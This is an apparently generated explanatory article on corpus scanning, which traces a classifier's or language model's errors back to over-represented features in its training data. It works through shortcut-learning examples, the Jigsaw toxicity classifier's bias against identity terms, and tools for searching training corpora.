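# Corpus scanning: searching training data for over-represented features that a model may have learned wrongly

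## How a model comes to rely on the wrong feature

Corpus scanning is a method of tracing a machine-learning model's mistakes back to its training data. When a model makes a suspicious error, developers search the training corpus, which includes every example used at any stage of training, for documents like the one the model got wrong. They then count how often each property of those documents appears with each possible answer. If a property appears with one answer far more often than with the others, the model may have mistakenly come to rely on it.

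*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists several names under which researchers have studied this kind of mistake, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them. A model can likewise give right answers for reasons unrelated to the question. The paper argues that predictive accuracy alone is not a sufficient check where an error could harm a patient.

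### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into groups, called classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. It learns its sorting rule from examples. Its developers collect the examples, attach the correct answer (the label) to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its answers fit the labels as closely as possible. A feature is any property of a document that someone can check and count, such as the presence of a word, the length of the text or the use of bullet points.

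*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes one of the simplest cases. Its classifier reduces a sentence to a count of its words and has one weight for every word in the vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words in the sentence to get a sum s, and computes the probability that the sentence is positive as 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 1 gives about 73%. Training finds the weights that make these probabilities fit the labels. When trained on sentences from film reviews, the classifier gave large positive weights to "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", as it should. But it also gave a large positive weight to "spielberg", and a more negative weight to "seagal", the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, than to "failure".

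Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 reviews, half of them positive. The base rate of "positive", meaning its share of the whole corpus, is then 50%. If 80 reviews mention Spielberg and 64 of those are positive, the share is 80%. The name is over-represented among positive reviews, which means it occurs there more often than expected from the base rate. A classifier that answered "positive" whenever the name appeared would be right for 64 of the 80 reviews, while a coin toss would be right for about 40. Training gives the name some weight because doing so reduces the error, regardless of why the name is associated with praise.

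Standard training minimises the average error over all training examples. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that this average does not depend on which feature produced an answer. If an irrelevant attribute correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the real evidence, the trained model will rely on the attribute. Few examples could correct this. In the invented corpus, only 16 of the 10,000 reviews are negative and mention Spielberg, and getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by 0.16 percentage points.

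Training data for a classifier pairs each image with a label but doesn't specify which features define the class. A common example, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses throughout, is a classifier that has to distinguish photographs of landbirds from photographs of waterbirds. Most of the waterbirds are photographed against water, so a model can reach high accuracy by using only the background. This imbalance exists in nature, but an imbalance can also come from how the data was collected, as it would if every waterbird picture had the same photographer's signature and no landbird picture did. A model can learn to rely on either kind just as readily.

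### Why held-out tests miss the fault

Developers normally split the collection at random, train a classifier on the larger part and measure its accuracy on the rest. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it is a poor way to catch reliance on Spielberg's name. A random fifth of the invented corpus would contain about 16 reviews that mention him, about 13 of them positive, so the bad rule would do as well there as it did in training. It would do worse once Spielberg made a bad film and negative reviews mentioned his name. Wang and Culotta make the general point that such correlations often do not reduce measured accuracy, because the training and test data share them.

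Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore solve the task using at least three features: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. It did very well on test pictures from the same source, but that result couldn't show which feature it used, because all three gave the right answers. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance fell to random guessing, so it had learned to use position.

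The same thing happens with real data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions to test how well image models trained to detect pneumonia carry over from one hospital system to another. Geirhos and colleagues describe such a model that did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the model could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone, and it had learned little about pneumonia.

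*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that a bigger test set will not help. Suppose a word is unrelated to the label, so that positive and negative examples containing it are equally common. If the people assembling the data discard each negative example containing the word with probability r, the share of positives among the remaining examples with that word is 1/(2 − r), or two thirds when r is one half. Collecting more examples in the same way only brings the measured share closer to two thirds, and the test portion has the same imbalance as the training portion.

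A test set without the imbalance exposes the fault. *SpurBreast* (Won et al., 2025) deliberately links a side feature, such as the patient's ethnicity, to the tumour label in the training and validation sets of breast scans, but not in the test set. A model that relies on this link can score high during development and significantly lower in the final test. Won et al. knew which link to leave out because they had created it. A developer with an ordinary corpus doesn't know and has to find the candidate features first, which is the purpose of a corpus scan.

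### Three separate claims

The suspicion that a model relies on the wrong feature involves three claims: the feature is over-represented in one class, the model uses it, and using it is wrong. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the next is false.

MNLI is a corpus of sentence pairs in which the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are about ten times as high when the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no", but two older language models trained on MNLI, BERT and RoBERTa, did not rely on this pattern. A review classifier that uses the word "not" to tell "the film is good" from "the film is not good" does rely on a feature, but it is a feature the classifier should use. All three claims hold for the pneumonia model and the hospital's metal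 token.

The MNLI result comes from *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which measured the imbalance in the corpus and then tested the models separately. It found three further features associated with contradiction that BERT used and RoBERTa did not. Both models had learned from the same corpus, so counting features in it could not have revealed this difference. This is perhaps the clearest reason to distinguish between a feature being over-represented and a model using it.

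A feature can also affect the correct label even when it is equally common under every label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, constructs a small artificial language in which negated and plain verbs are equally common in positive and negative reviews. The word "isn't" therefore doesn't predict a review's label by itself, but adding or removing it reverses a sentence's meaning.

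Researchers disagree about when it is wrong for a model to use a feature. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label, so every simple correlation between a word and a label is spurious. This applies even to "amazing" in a film review, because the word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately, but they want to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

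Eisenstein objects that this treats very different words alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define two quantities that capture this difference. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name is low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model must take it into account and goes wrong only if it relies on the word alone, for example by labeling a review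 negative whenever "not" appears.

The position of Eisenstein and of Joshi and colleagues is more useful for finding the cause of a particular error, because a rule that treated every predictive word as spurious would not help to choose between them. But applying their position requires knowledge of the task. Eisenstein says that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without knowledge of the domain. In the bird example, the background would be the proper evidence if the purpose were to sort the pictures by habitat. People can make this judgement fairly reliably in simple cases. When Wang and Culotta had two annotators mark words as genuine or spurious evidence, the two agreed on 96% of them.

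A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training corpus but should not decide it. Some researchers use the word more loosely. Ravuru and Srivastava call a correlation spurious whenever a class is more or less common among examples with some attribute than in the data overall (P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)). Taken literally, that definition covers "wonderful" in a film review, even though the word is legitimate evidence that the review is positive.

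### The procedure

Suppose that the review classifier marks the sentence "Spielberg's dullest film in years" as positive. An investigation would run as follows.

1. Someone marks the sentence as a suspected error. It is now the flagged example, from which the search starts.
2. The developers search the training corpus for documents that resemble it, here other short remarks about directors and their films.
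3. They list candidate features that the flagged example shares with those documents: the name, the word "film", the short length, the absence of any negation.
4. For each candidate, they count how many of the documents that have it belong to each class.
5. They compare those shares with the base rates. Short remarks may turn out to be positive about half the time, as reviews are in general, while remarks with the name are positive 80% of the time.
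6. They test the model. They replace the name with another director's, keep the rest of the sentence as it was, and see whether the answer changes.

The counts in steps 4 and 5 describe only the data. A gap in small numbers can arise by chance, so investigators add a statistical test. Only step 6 involves the model. The procedure has no step for deciding that a director's name should not matter, but someone usually decides this while listing the candidates. The decision can be delicate. Wang and Culotta note that the names of ethnic groups may be associated with the toxic class in online comments because those groups are often harassed. A toxicity classifier that penalised the word "gay" had a fault of this type.

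Other fields follow a similar order. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist for surgical data in which clinicians first flag variables that could not plausibly cause the outcome but may accompany it, such as an instrument that staff use mainly at one stage of a disease. The next steps are to check whether these variables are associated with the labels, and then to change the suspect variable in a controlled way and see how the model responds. Ravuru and Srivastava also identify candidate features, count them, and then test the model, but they start without a flagged example. Instead, a language model reads batches of training examples with the labels removed and proposes patterns. This approach can find a feature before it has caused a visible error. Starting from an error, however, gives investigators a specific problem to explain and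 far fewer features that might explain it.

The procedure requires access to the training corpus and a set of labels. A person who can only send inputs to a finished model can carry out step 6 on a guess, but has no training examples to count. The labels divide the examples into classes, which are needed to calculate a base rate for comparison. If the corpus has no labels, the examples have to be divided some other way.

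### Classes in chat models

Chat models write text rather than choose among classes, so they need a substitute for class labels. One source is preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same request with one response marked as better. Developers use these data to train a reward model, which scores responses, and the scores then guide the chat model's training. The mark serves as a label, with preferred responses in one class and rejected responses in the other. If each pair contributes one response to each class, the base rate is 50%. Features can be words, but also length, headings, lists or an apologetic tone.

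Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on RewardBench2, a collection of human preference judgements for evaluating reward models, and found many length and formatting features that were over-represented in either the preferred or the rejected responses. They did not test a particular reward model in that part of the work, so the result does not show whether any model has learned these features.

Developers can also sort a chat model's outputs by whether they show the habit that caused the complaint. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this when its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. The company compared outputs that contained either word with outputs for the same task that contained neither, which required no human labelling. The comparison pointed to one of the reward signals in training. OpenAI also searched the supervised fine-tuning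 data, which consists of example responses that a model learns to reproduce, and found many examples with the same two words.

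## A complete case: the toxicity classifier that penalised the word "gay"

The toxicity classifier mentioned earlier is a good early example of the method because its developers published every stage of the work, from the first suspicious scores to a corrected model. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) describe this work in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and presented the paper at a conference in 2018.

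The classifier scored comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss the articles they are writing. Its training corpus held 127,820 comments that human raters had marked as toxic or non-toxic. They counted a comment as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that named an identity, such as "I am a gay man".

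### Counting identity terms

The researchers suspected the identity terms themselves, so they listed 51 common ones by hand instead of searching the corpus for comments similar to the flagged sentence. They then compared how often each term occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" occurred in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. "Atheist" was about equally common in both, at 0.09% and 0.10%.

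These figures give the share of toxic comments that contain a word. It is often more useful to know the reverse, which is the share of comments with the word that are toxic. The conversion needs the base rate of toxic comments. Dixon and colleagues give this rate only for a separate test set, where it was 9.6%. If the training corpus had the same rate, then:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

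So about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. The ratio of these two shares, called the lift, is about 6. The borrowed 9.6% base rate doesn't affect the lift, because it cancels out and leaves 3% divided by 0.5%. If the 3% was rounded from a figure between 2.5% and 3.5%, the lift is between 5 and 7.

The table below shows the same calculation for ten of the thirteen terms with published figures. The last two columns are estimates from rounded percentages, and the last one also uses the borrowed base rate.

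| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Lift | Estimated toxic share among comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2.0 | 19% |
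| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 | 9% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 | 3% |

Some of these lifts are based on very few comments. "Transgender" occurred in about 26 comments, of which perhaps five were toxic, so its lift of 2 could be due to chance. "Gay" occurred in many more, about 640, of which about 370 were toxic.

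Unlike the word-counting classifier for film reviews, this classifier was a neural network that could take context into account, so in principle it could have learned that "gay" is harmless in some sentences and part of an insult in others. Dixon and colleagues explain that it had too little data to make this distinction necessary. By the estimate above, only about 270 of the 127,820 comments used the word harmlessly, so a network that treated it as toxic everywhere made few errors in training.

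### Why the high score was a mistake

Whether the score is a mistake also depends on what the classifier is for. Dixon and colleagues say that every model is meant to treat some inputs differently from others. Theirs was meant to give toxic comments higher scores, but not to distinguish between comments by the group they mentioned. They say a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others.

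They separate this bias from unfairness, which depends on how a website uses the scores. If the site deletes every comment above a certain score, people who write about being gay lose their comments. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner, and people who did not use the word wait longer. If the site publishes all comments in one batch after review, the bias may not affect any author. The researchers could not know how each site would use the model, so they tried to correct the model itself.

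### Adding harmless examples

The counts also show roughly how much data was missing. The estimated 368 toxic comments containing "gay" would make up 9.6% of comments with the word if there were about 3,835 in total. The corpus had about 639, so it needed roughly 3,200 more, all non-toxic. The base rate cancels out here too, because the number needed is 127,820 × (0.03 − 0.005).

Harmless comments with these words were rare on the talk pages, which caused the problem and could have made collecting thousands more very expensive or impossible. The researchers instead took passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were non-toxic. They had 1,000 of the passages labelled as a check, and 99.5% were non-toxic. They added 4,620 passages containing the terms with the largest imbalances. Repeating the calculation for "gay" for each of the nine over-represented terms in their published figures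 gives a total of about 4,900, close to the number they added.

They also had to balance the passages by length, because toxic comments tended to be short and the network was sensitive to length. Suppose 400 of the comments with "gay" were short and 300 of those were toxic. Adding 3,200 long encyclopedic passages would bring the overall toxic share down to 9.6%, but 75% of the short comments with the word would still be toxic. The network could then learn that "gay" signals toxicity in short comments and wrongly score "I am a gay man" as toxic. Dixon and colleagues therefore grouped the comments by length and added enough harmless passages to each group to correct its balance.

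### Testing the correction

The researchers compared three versions of the classifier with the same design. The baseline used the original corpus, the corrected version used the original corpus plus the 4,620 chosen passages, and the control used the original corpus plus 4,620 passages picked at random from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times because two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

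To test whether the models relied on identity terms, the researchers used templates to generate 77,000 short sentences, half of them toxic. One harmless template was "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and a toxic one was "I hate all ___". Each identity term filled the blank in turn, so any difference in scores between sentences from the same template had to come from the term.

A model's false positive rate is the share of harmless sentences that it wrongly marks as toxic. The researchers calculated this rate for all the template sentences together (FPR) and for the sentences containing each term t (FPR_t). They then added up the differences, ignoring whether each was positive or negative:

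False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

The result is zero if the model makes this error equally often for every term, and it grows as the rates for different terms diverge. The calculation needs a cut-off score above which a sentence counts as toxic. For each model, the researchers chose the cut-off at which the false positive rate on ordinary comments equalled the share of toxic comments that the model missed.

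They measured general performance on 31,866 ordinary comments using the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

| Version | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on template sentences | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
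|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| Control | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| Corrected | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

The false positive equality difference fell by 29% from the baseline, while the AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed. Each term can add at most 1 to a single model's sum, and the test used about 50 terms, so the baseline sum of 74 must be a total over the ten training runs. If so, the false positive rate for a typical term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the correction and 11 afterwards.

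The false negative column helps check for a possible side effect. Because all the added passages were harmless, the model could have learned to label any comment containing "gay" as harmless, including real insults. The false negative measure is the same kind of sum, calculated from the toxic sentences that a model misses, and it also went down slightly.

The control is the most useful part of the experiment. The added passages made the corpus larger and brought in neutral encyclopedic prose, and either change might have lowered the scores of harmless sentences regardless of the words they contained. But the control added the same number of passages from the same source, and its false positive equality difference was slightly worse than the baseline's. This is good evidence that the choice of passages produced the improvement, and therefore that the imbalance in the corpus had caused at least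 part of the fault.

The corrected model's passages were chosen for both their identity terms and their lengths. The researchers say that balancing by length was especially important, but they published no results for a model with only the terms balanced, so their figures don't show how much each kind of balancing contributed.

The correction also left much of the bias in place, and false positive rates still varied between terms. People had to think of the right terms, because the method would not have counted or corrected a word missing from the list of 51. Dixon and colleagues hoped later work would find the affected terms automatically. They also wanted to depend less on single words, because words like "white" and "black" occur in many contexts unrelated to identity.

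### What happened in the public classifier

Jigsaw used the same correction in Perspective API, its public service for scoring the toxicity of comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compared the service's first toxicity model with its sixth, which included the correction.

They used template sentences to measure how often a harmless sentence with a given term scored lower for toxicity than a toxic sentence without it. For "gay", this rose from 57% with the first model to 84% with the sixth. For "homosexual", it rose from 43%, below the 50% expected by chance, to 91%.

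A second measure, which compares harmless sentences only with other harmless sentences, changed much less. In the first model, a harmless sentence with "gay" scored higher than a harmless sentence from the rest of the set in about 98% of pairings, and in the sixth model it did so in about 97%. The scores of harmless sentences with "gay" had fallen enough for the model to rank more of these sentences below real insults, but the word still raised their scores.

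Borkan and colleagues also tested the two models on a new collection of 1.8 million real comments from online forums. There too, comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people were toxic more often (28.4%) than comments overall (8.0%). The sixth model did better than the first for most groups on comments under 100 characters, where the correction had added the most data. Across comments of all lengths, the two models differed much less. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and the developers had added no harmless examples for those groups.

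Comparing these results with the original counts suggests that lift is only a rough guide to what a model learns. "White" and "black" had similar lifts in the Wikipedia comments, with "white" slightly higher. But in the first public model, "black" clearly raised the scores of harmless sentences, while "white" hardly affected them. "Bisexual" also raised scores, although it was less common in toxic comments than in comments overall. This comparison is only suggestive, because the public model may not have been trained on exactly the same corpus.

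### Removing the association without new data

Adding thousands of suitable passages takes a lot of work, so other researchers looked for automatic alternatives. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) tested several on a corpus of 86,000 tweets. An ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 10.2% of the harmless tweets that contained an inoffensive identity term such as "gay", "female" or "Muslim". Classifiers trained with two methods designed to discourage reliance on known trigger words did no better, wrongly flagging 11.2% and 14.0%.

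The researchers also tried training on only a third of the tweets, selected in different ways. Training on tweets that were easy for a model to classify gave the lowest error rate, 5.9%, even though identity terms were more strongly correlated with toxicity in this selection (0.077) than in the full corpus (0.045). This classifier was worse overall on tweets with identity terms, but the result still shows that a weaker association in the data does not always produce a less biased model.

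For tweets in African American English, relabelling tweets worked better than changing which ones were selected. The researchers used the language model GPT-3 to translate tweets labelled toxic into a more widely used dialect. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. Relabelling cut the false positive rate on these tweets from 16.8% to 12.7%, while the best selection method cut it to 13.7%.

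A feature can be over-represented in the toxic class for two reasons. People may really use the word in insults, as they did with "gay" on the talk pages, or raters may have marked harmless comments as toxic. The first problem calls for more harmless examples and the second for better labels, but the counts in a corpus scan can look the same in both cases. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites evidence of the second problem from a 2022 study, in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

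### Toxicity classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Commercial classifiers still had the fault several years later. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services, from Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The services were found to rely often on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and missed hateful messages that avoided explicit language.

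Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic result in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, but it needs some caution. They tested Perspective API on text written by language models. It correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". The problem disappeared when they reran the test on the results of the study they were replicating, and they concluded that their own choice of cut-off scores had contributed to it.

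Newer systems often use a general-purpose language model as the classifier, and these seem less likely to react to an identity term alone. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four such models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups. One model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Part of this gap came from the full test set, which included reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of a group use about themselves) for only some of the groups. These accounted for 8 of the model's 13 errors on statements about Black people. When Wang and Song compared sentences that differed only in the group named, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

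Two of the four models showed a clearer fault in the other direction, missing hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models tended to describe these statements as personal dislike. Giving them a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex did not close the gap. All four models came from Chinese developers, and the templates have been public since 2021, so the results may not carry over to other models or to ordinary comments.

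Older classifiers can also affect language models when they are used to filter training data. One of the filters for Dolma, a large corpus for training language models, was a classifier trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. When *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested that classifier on harmless examples of queer slang, it marked 7.8% of them as toxic. A filter with this fault removes harmless uses of the words, the kind of example that Dixon and colleagues had to add.

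Perspective API has had a similar role. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found 29 in which researchers used it to filter training data for language models. Outside researchers could measure the service's biases but could not trace their source, because Jigsaw disclosed too little about Perspective's training data and how raters labelled it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026.

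## Finding the training documents that resemble a flagged example

Dixon and colleagues already suspected the identity terms, so they could start by counting them. Developers who have a flagged example but no suspected feature have to find similar documents first.

The results depend on how the search measures similarity. Two texts may share a phrase, many of the same words or only a topic. They may also look different to a reader but produce similar activity inside the model. Reading all of a large corpus for every search would take too long, so most methods first build an index, a data structure for finding relevant passages quickly.

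### Exact phrases

The strictest search finds every place where a phrase occurs word for word. It usually uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the nine-word corpus "the film was good but the film was long", the array starts with position 5, because the text from there begins with "but". Next come positions 2 and 7, where the text begins "film was good" and "film was long". The full array is 5, 2, 7, 4, 9, 1, 6, 3, 8.

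All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a program can find them by binary search. To find "film was", it checks the middle entry, position 9, where the text begins with "long". "Film" comes before "long" alphabetically, so the program repeats the step on the first half of the list. It finds the first and last matching entries this way and calculates the number of occurrences from their positions. Each step halves the list, so about 41 steps are enough to find either entry in a list of 1.4 trillion.

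*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine of this kind for corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models split text into. The index takes up seven bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for the whole collection. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the engine counted the occurrences of a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

A flagged output is usually too long to appear in full in the corpus, so a tool has to find the parts that do. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace to do this, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how it works. OLMoTrace splits the output into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest stretch that appears verbatim in the corpus. It then trims stretches that end mid-word and drops any that lie inside a longer match. For a short biography of the singer Celine Dion,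 the remaining matches included "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

Exact search misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It scored each search by where the true source ranked in the results, with 100% for first place, 50% for second, 33% for third and so on. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's average score was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method. Each renamed variable broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared. OLMoTrace did better than the competing method on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable.

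Ordinary prose causes the same difficulty. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had the language model Pythia continue quotations from Wikipedia. They selected runs of six tokens to which the model had each given a probability of at least 90%. Despite this confidence, only 41% of the 4,701 runs occurred in the training data. The share was 67% for text about drugs and 25% for nuclear physics. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the index divided text into tokens differently from the model, which can hide matches.

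Even a good match may not involve the part of the output that was flagged. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's preliminary reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The decision's share should be small, because a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it. But people normally flag the decision, and verbatim matches give little evidence of its origin.

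Researchers who train their own models can also use TokenSmith, an open-source library by Khan, Godbole and colleagues (2025). It reports how often and where a phrase occurs in a corpus, and it can show the data a model received at a given training step. It works directly on tokenized text, so researchers can change a few examples and train again without retokenizing the whole corpus, which can take more than a day for 500 billion tokens.

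### Comparing outputs with next-token counts

Exact counts can also give a prediction of what the model should write. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each time it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it had simply memorised its corpus, these probabilities would equal the shares found there:

P(next token | context) = count(context followed by the token) / count(context)

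If "the film was" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus and "good" follows it 200 times, the predicted probability of "good" is 20%. In corpus-scan terms, the context is the feature and the next token is the class.

In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) compared these predictions with the actual probabilities from Pythia models of many sizes. He measured the gap as half the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for no overlap. The gap was at most 0.0056 for 20% of the contexts. He balanced his sample of about 84,000 contexts across lengths and frequencies where possible, so the 20% figure doesn't carry over to ordinary text.

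The closest matches were mostly templates and standard pieces of code, which occur very often and always continue the same way. Many of the largest gaps came from contexts that occurred only once or twice, where the corpus contains one continuation but the model had learned from other text that many were possible. The models also did badly on some very common contexts. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the largest model had bigger gaps where the continuations in the corpus were more varied (a rank correlation of 0.81).

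A developer can use this comparison to check whether a suspicious word was the usual continuation in the training data. It works only for contexts that occur in that data, and it covers one token at a time. Izzo also studied models before they were trained to be chat assistants.

### Phrases that nearly match

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) extended suffix-array search to phrases with replaced, added or missing words. The program represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar uses have similar lists. Given the query "olympics gold medal", it first lists words similar to "olympics" and uses the suffix array to discard any that never occur in the corpus. It extends the remaining ones with words similar to "gold", discards the combinations that never occur, and does the same for "medal". With this early discarding and related shortcuts,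 each further word multiplied the number of lookups by 2.3 on average, compared with 5.2 without them.

If no words are added or missing, the program scores a candidate phrase as follows, where c_i is the similarity of the i-th pair of words and β is 10,000:

similarity = 1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − c_i) − 1))

The result stays close to the similarity of the least similar pair of words, so one unrelated word is enough to rule out a phrase. For example, "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62.

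On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of these searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The program also made exact search faster, because it reads from the disk only once per lookup. It finished 95% of exact searches within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for infini-gram. The index took 54 hours to build and occupies 21.6 terabytes, including the text.

Including near matches can greatly increase a count. "Olympics gold medalist" occurred 838 times in this corpus, while "olympic gold medalist" occurred 95,816 times, so an exact search for the first phrase would miss over 99% of the combined total. But the program rated "olympics silver medalist" as more similar than "olympic gold medallist", so someone has to read the results to notice that the silver phrase is about a different medal.

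Yoneda and colleagues also searched the corpus for questions from language model benchmarks. Exact matching marked 338 of 2,564 questions as present in the training data. The new program marked 36 more, and the researchers read these and judged 29 to be real cases. Because it compares single words, the program can't connect "U.S." with "United States".

### Entities with several names

A feature may be a person, place or organisation that documents refer to in many ways. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. An article may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", and a search for the full name misses those passages. Searching for "Buffalo" finds more passages about the team but also returns some about the city and the animal.

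The researchers solved this by labelling the corpus in advance. In English Wikipedia (3.6 billion tokens in 10.5 million chunks), they attached an identifier to each mention of an entity, with different identifiers for the football team and the city. They took the identifiers from links that Wikipedia's editors had added, a program that matches names to entities by context, and a program that works out which earlier name an expression like "the team" refers to. Searching for the team's identifier then finds mentions of the team under all its names.

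A test on 1,000 entities compared searching the labelled index with ordinary text search. A language model judged whether the retrieved chunks mentioned the right entity. The labelled index found more correct chunks for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on which text search it was compared with. Adding every known alias to the text search made its results worse, because many aliases have other meanings.

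A corpus must be labelled before anyone can search it. Labelling took five days on eight powerful processors for a corpus several hundred times smaller than the one Yoneda and colleagues searched. Most web text also lacks Wikipedia's links. But Gottesman and colleagues found that the name-matching program still worked reasonably well by itself, so the method might work on other corpora, though somewhat less well.

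### Weighted word overlap

When no particular phrase or entity stands out, a developer can use the whole flagged example as the query. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, scores each document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. OLMoTrace uses it to rank the documents in which it has found exact matches. A common version is:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

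IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The sum runs over the words t in the query q. The other symbols are:

- f is the number of times t occurs in document d.
- L is the length of d, and A is the average document length.
- N is the number of documents in the corpus, and n is the number that contain t.
- k limits the effect of repetition, and b sets how strongly length counts. Typical values are 1.2 and 0.75.

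IDF stands for "inverse document frequency". In the invented corpus of 10,000 film reviews, 80 mention Spielberg, which gives the name an IDF of about 4.8. If 4,000 reviews contain "film", that word has an IDF of about 0.9. Mentioning "Spielberg" therefore adds about five times as much to a review's score as mentioning "film".

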